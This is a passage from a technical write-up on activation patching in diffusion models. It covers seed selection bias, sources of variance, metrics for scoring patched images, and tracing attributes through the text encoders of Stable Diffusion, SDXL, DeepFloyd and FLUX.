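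Patching results for spatial attributes need a different interpretation because the prompt specifies part of the layout. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small models on images of two shapes with prompts such as "red square above blue circle". In models with random text embeddings, they found an attention head that combines the relation word with each image token's position and is active from the first step, when the image is still noise. Removing its attention to the relation words reduced the share of correct arrangements from 67% to 33%. Copying this head's output from a run with different noise might well move the square above the circle, but this would transfer the prompt's meaning rather than image content. To detect a transfer of image content, the experimenter would have to check details that the prompt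 leaves open, such as the exact distance between the shapes.

### Bias from discarding seeds

Experimenters often keep only the seeds whose clean image shows the attribute, since otherwise there is nothing to restore. The experiment then tests how the patch works on favourable seeds rather than in general. Li and colleagues found that correct images tend to share certain layouts, so the layers that are important in a filtered sample may matter only for those layouts.

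Filtering can also create an effect where none exists. Suppose the kept seeds have clean scores that average one standard deviation, or 0.03, above the mean for all seeds. If a patch rearranges the image without affecting the attribute, and $r = 0.8$ as before, the patched scores will average only $0.8 \times 0.03 = 0.024$ above the mean. The attribute appears to have weakened by 0.006, which is three times the standard error in the example above. This makes an injection look more effective at removing an attribute and a restoration look less effective, because the patched scores are compared with inflated clean scores. Requiring a minimum gap between clean and corrupted scores can cause the same bias.

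In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) filter seeds in the other direction. They change the prompt partway through a run, for example from "a person" to "an old person", and measure how often the new concept appears. They first discard seeds whose original image already shows the concept. If too few remain, they use the concept as a negative prompt while generating the original image. This avoids counting concepts that were already there, but it leaves the seeds least likely to produce them. A success rate for adding mountains to landscapes, for instance, would describe only landscapes that started without any. The same vision-language model also selects the seeds and scores the results, so its mistakes can affect both.

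Researchers should therefore report how many seeds they discarded and give results both for all seeds and for those they kept. The rule for discarding seeds should depend only on unpatched images. Using separate measures for selection and scoring also helps, because a chance error in one is less likely to recur in the other.

### Prompts and seeds as separate sources of variation

Published experiments vary widely in how many seeds they use. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* scores one image per prompt for each set of layers and averages over prompts. Mazur and colleagues use between 3 and 30 seeds per prompt. When they amplified red features for "a red apple and a blue cup", the cup turned red on three of five seeds and the background changed colour on the other two, so a test with a single seed could have missed either effect.

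Many seeds can't make up for a small number of prompts. On FLUX.1 [schnell], Mazur and colleagues tested their suppression of red features on eight prompts with 30 seeds each. The intervention destroyed the object in 33 of the 240 images (13.8%). These included all 30 images for "a blue strawberry on a white plate" and only three of the 210 images for the other seven prompts. The standard error is about 2 percentage points if the 240 images are treated as independent, but about 12 if the eight prompts are treated as the sample.

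A simple model separates the sources of variation. Suppose the experimenter runs $P$ prompts with the same $K$ seeds and records the effect of the patch for each combination. Let $v_P$ be the variance of the effect between prompts, $v_S$ the variance between seeds that is common to all prompts, and $v_E$ the remaining variance. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean effect}) = \frac{v_P}{P} + \frac{v_S}{K} + \frac{v_E}{PK}$$

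More seeds do nothing to reduce the first term, and more prompts do nothing to reduce the second. With invented standard deviations of 0.02 between prompts, 0.005 between seeds and 0.03 for the remainder, the standard errors are:

| Design | Patched images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, the same single seed for all | 100 | 0.0062 |
| 100 prompts, a different seed for each | 100 | 0.0036 |
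| 10 prompts, the same 100 seeds | 1,000 | 0.0064 |
| 100 prompts, the same 10 seeds | 1,000 | 0.0027 |

An experimenter who can run only one seed per prompt should use a different seed for each prompt, but the same seed for the patched and unpatched images of that prompt.

*The FID Lottery* (2026) similarly separates two sources of variation for model training. With ten sampling seeds per trained model, variation between samples adds less than 5% to the variance of the average, so greater precision requires training more models.

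Many papers compute intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the average. *ORCA* (2026) resamples individual images from a pool of 2,212, with four images for each of 553 prompts. Under the model above, with new seeds for each prompt, the estimated variance is about $(v_P + v_S + v_E)/PK$. This is too small for conclusions about new prompts, because $v_P$ should be divided by the number of prompts instead of the number of images, and too large for conclusions about these 553 prompts alone, because $v_P$ should then be left out.

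If the results of a patching experiment should apply to new prompts, the experimenter can compute the confidence interval by resampling whole prompts, keeping all the images for each prompt together. If every prompt uses the same seeds, the experimenter should resample the seeds as well, which gives a somewhat wide but safer interval. In both cases, each patched image must stay with its unpatched partner, or the interval loses the precision gained from pairing.

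## Measuring the effect on the finished image

A denoiser doesn't output a probability for "red" or "Van Gogh", so the experimenter has to evaluate the finished image with another neural network, a set of rules or a human judge. These evaluators also make mistakes, some of which can look like findings about the denoiser.

### CLIP-Score and the indirect effect

Basu and colleagues used CLIP-Score, which *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced for judging image captions. CLIP has an image encoder alongside its text encoder, and the score of a picture $x$ against a caption $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that the two encoders produce:

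$$\text{CLIPScore}(x,c) = \frac{f_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot f_{\text{text}}(c)}{\lVert f_{\text{image}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_{\text{text}}(c)\rVert}$$

Papers often multiply the score by a constant. In practice, scores fall within a narrow range. When Basu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion to remove the styles of 50 artists, the average score against the artists' names fell only from 0.29 to 0.21.

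For a patch at layer $i$, which gives the picture $x_i$, they define the indirect effect as

$$\big|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x_i, c) - \text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{corr}}, c)\,\big|$$

where $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted picture. They then drop the second term, which is the same for every layer tested on a caption.

Leaving out the corrupted picture's score, which is the same for every layer, preserves the ranking of the layers for a plain difference, but not for an absolute one. Suppose the corrupted picture scores 0.22, and patches at three layers give 0.28, 0.23 and 0.14. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.01 and 0.08, so the third layer ranks first, although its patch made the picture match the caption even less than the corrupted picture did. The patched score alone ranks that layer last, which is correct when searching for layers that restore the attribute. But without the corrupted score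 for comparison, a reader can't tell from 0.23 that the second layer recovered almost nothing. The signed difference shows both the direction and the size of the effect, and the normalised score described earlier also puts it on a common scale.

### From scores to a list of layers

Basu and colleagues needed a cut-off score to list the causal layers for each attribute. They set it in four steps.

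1. For each attribute, they took 10 prompts, restored the layers one at a time, and collected yes-or-no ratings from people on whether each picture was faithful to its caption.
2. They kept the layers that passed on all 10 prompts.
3. They averaged each remaining layer's CLIP-Score over the 10 prompts, and took the lowest of these averages as the threshold for that attribute.
4. They applied the threshold to the full set of probe captions and called the layers above it causal.

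The threshold therefore depends on one layer's average over ten prompts. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 across prompts, as in the earlier example on seeds, that average has a standard error of about 0.009, more than a tenth of the 0.08 difference between the edited model and the original. Taking the lowest of several noisy averages also biases the threshold downwards, so too many layers pass. The paper doesn't report the number of raters or how often they agreed.

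A threshold can also make an effect that is spread smoothly across layers look as if it is confined to one. Suppose the corrupted picture scores 0.220 and patches at six neighbouring layers give 0.244, 0.247, 0.249, 0.251, 0.248 and 0.245. A threshold of 0.250 yields one causal layer and a threshold of 0.246 yields four, although the six recoveries range only from 0.024 to 0.031.

Each attribute has its own threshold, so a layer can count as causal for style but not for colour even if it scores the same on both. The paper's finding that different attributes depend on different sets of layers is based partly on these thresholds. Plotting every layer's score with a confidence interval, and showing how the list of causal layers changes as the threshold moves, would let readers judge how much the thresholds affect the finding.

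### What CLIP-Score misses

CLIP-Score compares one vector for the whole picture with one vector for the whole caption. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes earlier evidence that CLIP treats objects and attributes as an unordered collection in this comparison. A picture of a red apple and a blue cup may score about as well against "a blue apple and a red cup" as against the correct caption, in which case a patch that swapped the two colours would hardly change the score.

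*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) tested scores such as CLIP-Score on Winoground, a benchmark in which each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. CLIP-Score performed at chance, while people matched both pairs correctly on 85.5% of the items.

The results are better for ordinary generated images. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) compared CLIP-Score and its own object-detector method with 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images. CLIP-Score was converted to a yes-or-no answer using the threshold that best matched the annotators on each task, which gave it an advantage. It agreed with the annotators on 80% of judgements, compared with 83% for the detector and 88% between two annotators. It was slightly better than the detector for single objects and for the colour of one object, but 22 percentage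 points worse for counting. CLIP-Score is therefore a reasonable first measure of whether a patch restored the vase in an image captioned "a photo of a vase in a room". It is a poor measure for a study of counts or positions.

CLIP-Scores can agree much less with human ratings on other material. *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) compared them with expert ratings of illustrations for simplified texts and found a correlation of 0.13, or 0.17 after standardising each expert's ratings. Some of these texts were hard to draw, such as a sentence giving a footballer's date of birth and his clubs, so these correlations probably understate how well CLIP-Score works on simple prompts such as "a blue car".

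CLIP-Score also doesn't show why an image received a particular score. If a patched picture of a red bicycle against a brick wall scores 0.25 instead of 0.29, the bicycle may no longer be red, or the wall may no longer be brick.

### Detectors, rules and text recognition

An object detector makes it possible to check the presence, number, position and colour of objects separately. Ghosh and colleagues use Mask2Former, which outlines each object it finds and gives a confidence value. They treat an object as present if the confidence exceeds 0.3. For counting, they raise the threshold to 0.9, because the detector tends to find too many copies of an object when several are present. They compare the centres of the objects' bounding boxes to determine whether one object is left of or above another. For colour, they crop the image to the object's box, paint the background grey, and use CLIP to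 choose among candidate colour words.

They chose these settings by comparing the output with human labels, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if both raters chose labels at random in their usual proportions. On prompts with two objects of different colours, the colour check had a kappa of 0.01 (no better than chance) without cropping and masking and 0.49 with both, while two annotators had a kappa of 0.65. Raising the confidence threshold for counting improved kappa from 0.37 to 0.65, so a poorly chosen threshold could have hidden most of a patch's effect on the number of objects.

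Kappa is unreliable when nearly every picture gets the same label. If both raters accept 95% of the pictures and agree on 90%, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is about −0.05. This is why the detector's kappa for single objects was near zero even though almost all its answers were right.

The detector can recognize only the 80 kinds of object in its training set, and it performs poorly on clip art and overlapping copies. This could produce a false result in a study of artistic style, because restoring Van Gogh's style may lower the detection rate for houses even if every picture still contains one.

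A detector may also do worse on newer models' images. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making images follow complex prompts, used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of its images that the GenEval program had marked as wrong. GPT-5.5 judged 190 (83.7%) of them correct. The audit doesn't give the program's overall error rate, because it covered only the failures and used a model instead of people. But it suggests that researchers patching a current model should check a sample by hand before relying on the 2023 figures.

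Experimenters don't need a learned detector to score very simple pictures. Wang and colleagues, whose models draw two coloured shapes on a grey background, segment the image with standard image-processing tools and compute four yes-or-no scores: whether the colours are present, whether the shapes are present, whether each colour is on the right shape, and whether the shapes are in the right arrangement. Separate scores show what kind of damage an intervention does. For example, blocking one attention head's access to the object words reduced the share of pictures with the right shapes from 90% to 76%.

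For lettering, the natural instrument is an optical character recognition (OCR) program. Staniszewski and colleagues calculate the letter overlap mentioned earlier as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the recognised characters that occur in the word, and recall is the share of the word's characters that the program found. If the word is "spring" and the program reads "string", precision and recall are both 5/6, so $F_1$ is 0.83. The order of the letters doesn't affect the score, so "silent" would score 1 for "listen". The Levenshtein distance is therefore also reported. It is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one word into the other, which is 4 for "silent" and "listen".

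One study used EasyOCR, a plain text-recognition program, because multimodal models had guessed words from the visual context even when the words were not in the picture. Such a model might read "STOP" on a red octagonal sign with garbled letters. A patch that changed the scene but not the lettering would then appear to have changed the word. However, a plain program can miss distorted letters that a person could read. *T2LSC-Bench* (2026) checks the lettering with both an OCR program and a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Fixed rules settle most disagreements between the two, and people review the rest.

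### Question-answering scores

Many attributes have no detector or recognition program, but a vision-language model can answer questions about them from the picture. VQAScore, proposed in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, is the probability that such a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports that VQAScore got every pairing right for 46.0% of Winoground items, well above CLIP-Score but about half the human figure. In a comparison of text-to-image models, *FlagEvalMM* (2025) found a correlation of 0.76 between VQAScore and people's ratings of how well pictures matched their prompts.

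Other methods split the prompt into several small questions, which a language model usually writes. *GenAI-Bench* warns that the generated questions are often irrelevant or wrong, especially for complex prompts. A patching experiment can avoid this problem because its prompts come from templates, so the experimenter can write the questions once. For "a red bicycle against a brick wall", the questions might be "Is there a bicycle?", "Is the bicycle red?" and "Is the wall made of brick?".

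Benchmarks combine the answers into one number. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports both the arithmetic and the geometric mean for GenEval 2, a successor to GenEval. If three answers score 1 and the fourth 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.78 and the geometric mean 0.56, so the geometric mean penalises a single failure more heavily. For patching, it is better to keep the answers separate, because a patch that turns the bicycle blue should change the answer about its colour but not the one about the wall.

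These judges can agree closely with people. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), the automatic evaluation matched the majority of three annotators on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). On 117 harder questions, asking the model directly gave only 68.4% agreement, but tying each answer to evidence in the picture raised this to 91.5%. Three judge models agreed with one another on more than 96% of the 365 questions. This agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

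The choice of judge can change the result even for whole systems. *TIIF-Bench* (2025) reports that on another benchmark, GPT-4o rated images from Midjourney v7 highly, while specialised vision models rated them markedly lower. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples of the automatic evaluator EvalMuse failing on negation and counting. These examples were chosen to promote the paper's own evaluator, so they show that the failures occur but not how often.

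Scores also vary from image to image. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates that, with one image per prompt, the overall GenEval 2 score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2 [klein]. Averaging four seeds per prompt halves this. With one image per prompt, a one-point difference between two layers could therefore easily be chance, unless using the same seeds for both removes much of the variation.

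### Measuring what should have stayed the same

The measures so far are mostly target metrics, which show whether the intended attribute changed. A preservation metric compares the patched picture with a reference picture to find out how much else changed. Let $x$ and $y$ be two pictures with $N$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The mean squared error (MSE) and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) are

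$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(x_j-y_j)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

An MSE of 0.01 corresponds to a PSNR of 20 decibels, and an MSE of 0.001 to 30. For a single pair of images, the two metrics carry the same information, so reporting both doesn't provide a second check.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows and averages the results:

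$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

In each window, $\mu$ is the mean of each picture, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two pictures. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by numbers near zero. Identical pictures score 1.

All three compare pixels at the same position. If a patch shifts a brick wall sideways by half a brick, a person may not notice, but the pixel values change almost everywhere. LPIPS is less sensitive to such shifts. It runs both images through a trained vision network and adds up the squared differences between their features at several layers, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A coarser measure compares only the final vectors from an image encoder such as CLIP's. It responds mainly to changes in content and may miss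 a small blemish.

A preservation metric computed over the whole picture also penalises the intended change. Suppose a bicycle covers 5% of a picture and a patch changes only the bicycle's pixel values, each by 0.5. The MSE is then 0.0125, the same as for random noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 over the entire picture. Measuring the bicycle and its surroundings separately distinguishes these cases but requires a mask.

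Which image to compare the patched image with depends on the direction of the patch. For an injection, it is the unpatched recipient image. For a restoration, the distance from the clean image is more informative than the distance from the corrupted one, because complete success would reproduce the clean image. A large distance from the corrupted image may therefore be a good sign. A raw value, such as an LPIPS of 0.3, is easier to interpret next to the LPIPS between the clean and corrupted images, and between two unpatched images from different seeds.

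An evaluation needs both preservation and target metrics, because a patch that does nothing preserves the image perfectly, while one that replaces the whole run with the donor's gets a perfect target score. Staniszewski and colleagues saw both failures in Stable Diffusion XL as they varied the number of layers they patched. The old word stayed on the sign when they patched too few layers. Patching too many lowered SSIM and changed other parts of the pictures. For example, a robot acquired Japanese lettering on its chest, and a fish disappeared from another picture.

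A comparison by Mazur and colleagues shows how misleading a target metric can be. In their test of suppressing red features on FLUX.1 [schnell], described earlier, they tried four rules for choosing three features to suppress alongside the main red feature. Each figure is a percentage of the 240 images in its row.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
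| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| With the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| With the three most often active alongside it | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| With three chosen from an attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

Measuring only whether the object was still red would have favoured the rule based on a neutral prompt, which scored 0.8% mostly by destroying the object. The last two rules have similar results for the requested colour, and the difference between them is not statistically significant, so much of the case for the attribution graph depends on the final column.

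### Blind human labels

Mazur and colleagues got these figures from human annotators. Each annotator saw the prompt, the baseline image and the altered image from the same seed, then answered one question by choosing from labels fixed in advance. Annotators weren't shown which intervention had produced the image, and the order was shuffled within each experiment. Blinding and shuffling prevent the experimenter from expecting success where a hypothesis predicts it, and fixed labels prevent the experimenter from inventing a new category after seeing the results.

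The study covers 4,099 such items in ten experiments. Three annotators labelled five of the experiments. Their pairwise kappa was 0.71 to 0.80 when the five were pooled, and 0.60 to 0.86 for individual experiments. Each item in these experiments was given the majority label, or the first annotator's label in the 53 cases without a majority. The other five experiments, including the one in the table, had a single annotator, so agreement could not be measured.

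Mazur and colleagues then gave the same instructions and pictures to a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In four of the five experiments that had three annotators, the model agreed with an annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. When the model's judgments replaced the annotators', every comparison between conditions kept the same direction, and most rates changed by no more than 7 percentage points.

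The model used to label the images did badly on one experiment, in which the researchers suppressed features for things associated with baseball and so turned baseball bats into plain wooden sticks. Human annotators judged that 87.5% of the pictures had kept the object's shape but lost its identity, while the model put only 37.5% in this category. Of 114 stick-like objects that the annotators no longer recognised as bats, the model labelled 53 as clear bats. Both the annotators and the model were given the prompt, which named the bat. The model's errors resemble the guessing that Staniszewski and colleagues saw in multimodal text recognition. Patching experiments are especially prone to such errors because the altered attribute is so often the one that the rest of the scene suggests.

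In the model's ratings, the difference in object destruction between the last two rows of the table was also smaller, 2.5 percentage points instead of 7.9, and no longer significant. The model was the only rater for FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the destruction rates quoted earlier for those two, 7.2% and 33.3%, are less certain.

Labelling thousands of pictures by hand is expensive, but a few hundred labelled pictures are enough to test an automatic measure. These should include patched pictures, because published figures on how well automatic measures agree with human labels come mostly from unpatched ones, and patching may produce smeared or half-formed objects that were rare in those tests.

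### Saturation and changes in the predicted noise

A yes-or-no measure misses changes that don't cross its cut-off. Ghosh and colleagues gave every version of Stable Diffusion from 1.1 to XL a score of 0.97 or 0.98 for drawing a single object, so the task no longer distinguishes these models. In patching, a cut-off can also exaggerate differences. Suppose a bicycle counts as red once its colour is more than halfway from grey to red. A layer that restores 45% of the colour scores 0 and one that restores 55% scores 1, so colour appears to be located in the second layer alone. A graded measure, such as the average redness inside the bicycle's outline or the judge's probability of "yes", would show that the two layers have similar effects.

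The predicted noise is graded as well, and needs no judge. Let $e_{\text{clean}}$, $e_{\text{corr}}$ and $e_{\text{patched}}$ be the three predictions computed on the same latent at the same step. The share of the clean prediction that a patch recovers is

$$\frac{(e_{\text{patched}} - e_{\text{corr}})\cdot(e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{corr}})}{\lVert e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{corr}}\rVert^2}$$

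This measure is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean prediction. A patch that changes the prediction in an unrelated direction also scores 0, so the length of $e_{\text{patched}} - e_{\text{corr}}$ should be reported too. Unlike the squared distance from the unpatched output, this measure has a useful gradient at the starting point, and computing it doesn't require generating a complete image for each layer.

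However, this measure treats all parts of the latent alike, so a difference in the texture of the wall counts as much as an equally large difference in the colour of the bicycle. Like other single-step effects, it can help shortlist layers but cannot show that a layer controls redness in the finished image.

Internal measures can also change when the picture does not, so an experimenter who measures only features may wrongly conclude that the model followed the prompt. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", Mazur and colleagues found that features for emptiness were active on the text side of FLUX.1 [schnell], but the cat was absent from only 8.75% of the pictures. Amplifying those features raised this to 12.5%, whereas suppressing the features for the cat removed it from all 80 pictures. A feature for roundness was much weaker for "a bicycle with square wheels" than for one with round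 wheels, but the model still drew round wheels.

### A measure that shares the model's encoder

Basu and colleagues used CLIP to score images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose text encoder also comes from CLIP. They don't say which version of CLIP computed the scores. If both use the same encoder, the score may miss the model's mistakes. For example, if the encoder hardly distinguishes "a red cube on a blue sphere" from the same phrase with the colours swapped, the denoiser may draw the wrong version, and the image may still get a high CLIP-Score. The overlap is only partial, because the denoiser receives a vector for every token, while the score uses one vector for the whole caption.

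Ghosh and colleagues chose OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 to compute CLIP-Score because it agreed best with human judgments, but it also supplies the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 36.2, almost the same as DeepFloyd IF-XL, which uses the T5 encoder and scored 36.5. Yet annotators judged 57% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to be correct, compared with 72% of those from IF-XL. The shared encoder may have raised Stable Diffusion's score, but CLIP-Score's weakness in counting could also have narrowed the gap.

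Detectors and question-answering models can have the same problem if they share a component or a developer with the image model. GenEval checks colour with CLIP ViT-L/14, and the first version of Stable Diffusion uses the same CLIP model's text encoder. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* evaluates Qwen-Image with Qwen3-VL, a judge from the same developer, but also gives the same questions to InternVL3.5, which is from a different family. A patching study can likewise use a second judge on a sample of its images. If the two judges rank the layers differently, the experimenter needs human labels before reporting where the attribute is.

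## Patching the text encoder

The text encoder runs once per prompt, before the denoiser starts, so a patch inside it needs only a layer and a token position, not a denoising step. The donor activation is the same for every seed because the encoder never receives the latent. The patched output enters the conditional branch at every step, so one altered vector affects 50 denoiser calls in a 50-step run, and guidance amplifies the change each time.

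A complete sweep still takes a lot of compute. Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder has 12 blocks of two layers each, so with 77 token positions there are 24 × 77 = 1,848 possible patches per prompt. The experimenter can shorten this list before generating any images by dropping patches that leave the encoder's corrupted output unchanged, since they will leave the image unchanged too.

### One layer at one token

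Basu and colleagues traced the text encoder with the same three runs, probe captions and score they used for the U-Net. For the caption "A photo of a sandwich in the room", they added noise to the embedding of "sandwich" before the encoder's first layer, then restored the clean activation at one layer and one token at a time.

Patching restored the attribute only at the first self-attention layer, on the last token of the subject's name. This was true for objects, style, colour and action, and also in Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose encoder has 46 layers instead of 24 by Basu and colleagues' count. They contrast this result with language models, where feed-forward layers in the middle of the network matter most for facts.

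### What the patch repairs by construction

The first layer may owe some of its success to the design of the experiment. Each layer of the encoder adds its output to the vector it receives. Let $x$ be the clean embedding of the last subject token, $n$ the noise, and $A$ and $A'$ the outputs of the first self-attention layer in the clean and corrupted runs. After that layer, the vector at this token is

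$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{clean:}\quad & x + A\\
\text{corrupted:}\quad & x + n + A'\\
\text{restored, layer output only:}\quad & x + n + A\\
\text{restored, whole vector:}\quad & x + A
\end{aligned}
$$

The replacement rule of Basu and colleagues is compatible with both kinds of restoration. Copying the whole vector would remove all the noise from this token and leave damage only in other tokens, so restoration would almost certainly succeed.

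However, the results of Basu and colleagues suggest that they copied only the self-attention layer's output. The feed-forward layer after it processes each token separately, so copying a token's whole vector just before or just after the feed-forward layer must give exactly the same image. But in their sweep, which included both layers, only the self-attention layer restored the attribute.

If the patch copied only the output, the noise $n$ remains, and how much it matters depends on its length relative to $A$. Suppose the noise is three times as long as the embedding, and $A$ is roughly orthogonal to the embedding. The remaining error is then about 0.3 times the length of the clean vector if $A$ is ten times as long as the embedding, and about twice the length of the clean vector if $A$ is only as long as the embedding.

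The first layer has an advantage here too. Let $F_j$ and $F'_j$ be the outputs of layer $j$ in the clean and corrupted runs. Immediately after the experimenter restores layer $k$, the error at this token is

$$n + \sum_{j<k} (F'_j - F_j)$$

For the first layer the sum is empty. For every later layer it includes the damage from all the layers before it.

A late repair also has fewer layers in which to reach other tokens. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) points out that CLIP's training compares the end token's vector with the image, and that tokens in the encoder cannot attend to later ones. This makes the end token especially important. After a repair at the first self-attention layer, the end token can attend to the repaired vector in 11 more layers. After a repair at the sixth it can do so in six, and after one at the last it cannot do so at all. Patching a middle layer could therefore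 fail to restore the meaning of "Van Gogh" even if that layer contributes a great deal to it.

A simple control is to remove the noise from the last subject token's embedding before the first layer runs. If this restores the image as well as patching the first layer does, the original result shows that the token matters but gives little evidence about the layer's role. It would also help to inject the first layer's output from the Monet prompt into an intact Van Gogh run, which has no noise to repair.

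### Editing the weights as a check

Basu and colleagues tested the location by changing the encoder's weights. A self-attention layer ends by multiplying its result by an output matrix. To remove Van Gogh's style, they looked for a new matrix $W$ that gives "Van Gogh" the output that the old matrix $W_{\text{old}}$ gives "painting":

$$\min_{W}\; \sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W - W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

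Here $k_i$ is the attention result at the last subject token of the $i$-th prompt to be changed, and $v_i$ is the desired output. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The problem has an exact solution that takes under a second to compute.

Editing the first self-attention layer (layer 0) changed the images as intended, while editing layers 1 to 11 had little effect. For outdated facts, such as who is President of the United States, editing layer 0 lowered the images' CLIP-Score with the old answer from 0.28 to 0.23 and raised their score with the new answer from 0.22 to 0.29.

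The edit is good evidence that the first layer's output strongly influences the picture. The embedding of "Gogh" bypasses the layer unchanged, yet the edit still removes the style, so the layer's output apparently outweighs the embedding. If so, the restoration would also succeed despite the remaining noise. A large output from the first layer could therefore explain both results, even if the encoder stores what it has learned about artists elsewhere.

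The failed edits in layers 1 to 11 are weaker evidence, because Arad and colleagues successfully edited later layers of the same encoder. They changed a feed-forward layer instead of a self-attention layer, and first searched for an output vector that would move the end token's final vector towards the desired answer. Layer 9 worked best on one dataset, where the edited prompts produced the new answer in 98.2% of images, and layer 7 worked best on another, where they did so in 93.4%. Lower layers worked better for facial expressions.

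The two methods differ in the strength of their edits. Basu and colleagues replace one layer's contribution with the one it would have made for "painting", but by layer 7 the earlier layers have added information about Van Gogh, which stays in the vector. Arad and colleagues search for a contribution that overrides this information. An edit can therefore fail at a layer because the method is too weak there, even if the layer carries the attribute.

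The edit changes the text encoder's link from a name to a style, so the denoiser can also still generate images in Van Gogh's style. Basu and colleagues report that the prompt "Starry night painting", which shares no tokens with "Van Gogh", bypassed the edit.

### SDXL and DeepFloyd

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* repeated the tracing on more models. It again found the single causal location in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not in Stable Diffusion XL or DeepFloyd IF. The paper concludes that a single location arises only when a model uses a CLIP text encoder by itself. This fits the four models but does not explain why they differ. The two failures probably have different causes, since Stable Diffusion XL has two CLIP-type encoders and DeepFloyd IF has one T5 encoder.

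In Stable Diffusion XL, each token's vector joins 768 numbers from one text encoder with 1,280 from another. If the experimenter adds noise to "Van Gogh" in both encoders and restores a layer in only one, the other encoder's part of the vector stays corrupted. If the experimenter adds noise in only one encoder, the other still supplies the artist's name, so the image may keep the artist's style and leave nothing to restore. Either experiment could therefore make a layer look unimportant even if it is decisive within its own encoder.

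With T5, the choice of token is more likely to be a problem. T5's attention is bidirectional, so its first layer can spread the noise to every token in the prompt. The last subject token may also be the wrong one to restore. The same paper gives a similar reason why its weight edits failed on DeepFloyd: other tokens carry essential information about the attribute.

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested FLUX.1 [schnell], another model with a T5 encoder. They encoded a full prompt, kept the output vector of one token, replaced all the others with vectors from a sequence of padding, and generated an image. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the vector for "Gate" was enough to produce the bridge. Restoring only the last token of either name would have missed the token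 that produced the image.

For 89% of 3,891 words and phrases, at least one token produced the whole item by itself, and usually only one or two did. Removing the other tokens left 98% of the correct images correct. Removing them also reduced the failure rate from 16.5% to 13%, so a patch that only deletes information can improve an image.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether a token's vector contains other items from the prompt, and found that it seldom does. For "a green dog", images generated from the vector for "dog" showed no sign of green. In 10.7% of 15,950 pairs of items, one item appeared in images generated from the other. In "a pool by a table", for example, the vector for "pool" produced a pool table. The percentage is uncertain because the vision-language model that judged the images agreed with people on only 81% of a small sample of such cases.

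DeepFloyd may also differ from Stable Diffusion in the length of its first layer's output relative to the noise. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could restore the first layer's output at all subject tokens, then at every token. In Stable Diffusion XL, the experimenter could also restore it in both encoders at once.

### Several encoders and a pooled vector

Newer models often have more than one route from the prompt to the denoiser. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists the routes for three of the models below.

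| Model | Vectors for each token | Pooled vector |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP ViT-L | none |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP ViT-L, CLIP ViT-bigG and T5-XXL | both CLIP encoders |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | T5-XXL | CLIP ViT-L |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | Qwen3 | none |

Suppose an experimenter runs FLUX.1 on "a red bicycle" and replaces the T5 vectors with those for "a blue bicycle". The pooled CLIP vector still comes from the red prompt, so the T5 vectors may carry the colour even if the bicycle stays partly red. In the pelican experiment, the pooled vector cannot explain the difference between "lic" and "pe" if it was the same for both.

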